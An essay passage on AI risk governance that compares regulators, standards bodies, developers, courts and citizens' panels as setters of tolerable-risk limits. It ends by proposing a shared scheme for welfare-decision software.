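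Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. They contrast regulators with companies, which gain from a release while other people bear much of the risk. A regulator can also collect reports from every hospital and change a limit within months. Its main weakness is that it can change what the public has to tolerate without anyone having voted for it. This is a reason to let the government define tolerable risk, as the British nuclear review proposed. A regulator also needs enough skilled staff to check a developer's estimates, or it will end up approving whatever limit the developer proposes.

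Standards bodies are good at settling details that laws leave out, such as how many prescriptions to sample and who should check the answers, but they are a poor choice to set the limit itself. Their members may know how to measure wrongful refusals, but nobody elected them to decide how many a poor family should have to tolerate. The car industry's standard leaves that kind of question open.

A developer knows its model best and can stop a release the same day, as OpenAI did before any regulator could have acted. But the developer also pays for the delay and can rewrite its own standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A developer's limit is therefore most useful when it is stricter than the public one.

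One injured person can take a case to court without first persuading a minister or a company. Robodebt's victims won compensation that way, and the British test of gross disproportion came from a case about a miner's death. But courts act after the harm, and liability deters an operator only if victims can prove their cases. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million for each death it prevents, and courts award £2 million for a death. An operator that expects every family to win saves money by paying for the safeguard. If only one family in three can prove that the software was to blame, the operator expects to pay about £670,000 per death and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. The EU had planned a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it. Uuk told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection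 when AI companies' experiments harm them.

Citizens' panels can include the people who bear the risk and give them time to learn about it. In the British workshops on driverless cars, participants' views changed as they learned more, which a quick survey would have missed. But a small panel can't speak for a country, and another panel might answer differently. If members disagree as widely as the psychiatric patients and doctors did about restraints, the choice of members could largely determine the result. A panel also can't enforce its answer, so a company or minister who dislikes the answer can ignore it.

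No single body has the legitimacy, knowledge and speed to set the limit alone, but several could share the task. For software that decides welfare claims, a panel of claimants and taxpayers could discuss how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. After considering the panel's reasons, the legislature would choose the ratio and set the highest risk of wrongful refusal that any group of claimants may face. The regulator would turn these into a maximum error rate for each kind of mistake, publish the rates before any test, and lower them when better safeguards became affordable. A standards body would specify the test, the developer would supply the evidence, and courts would award compensation to families still harmed by the software's errors.
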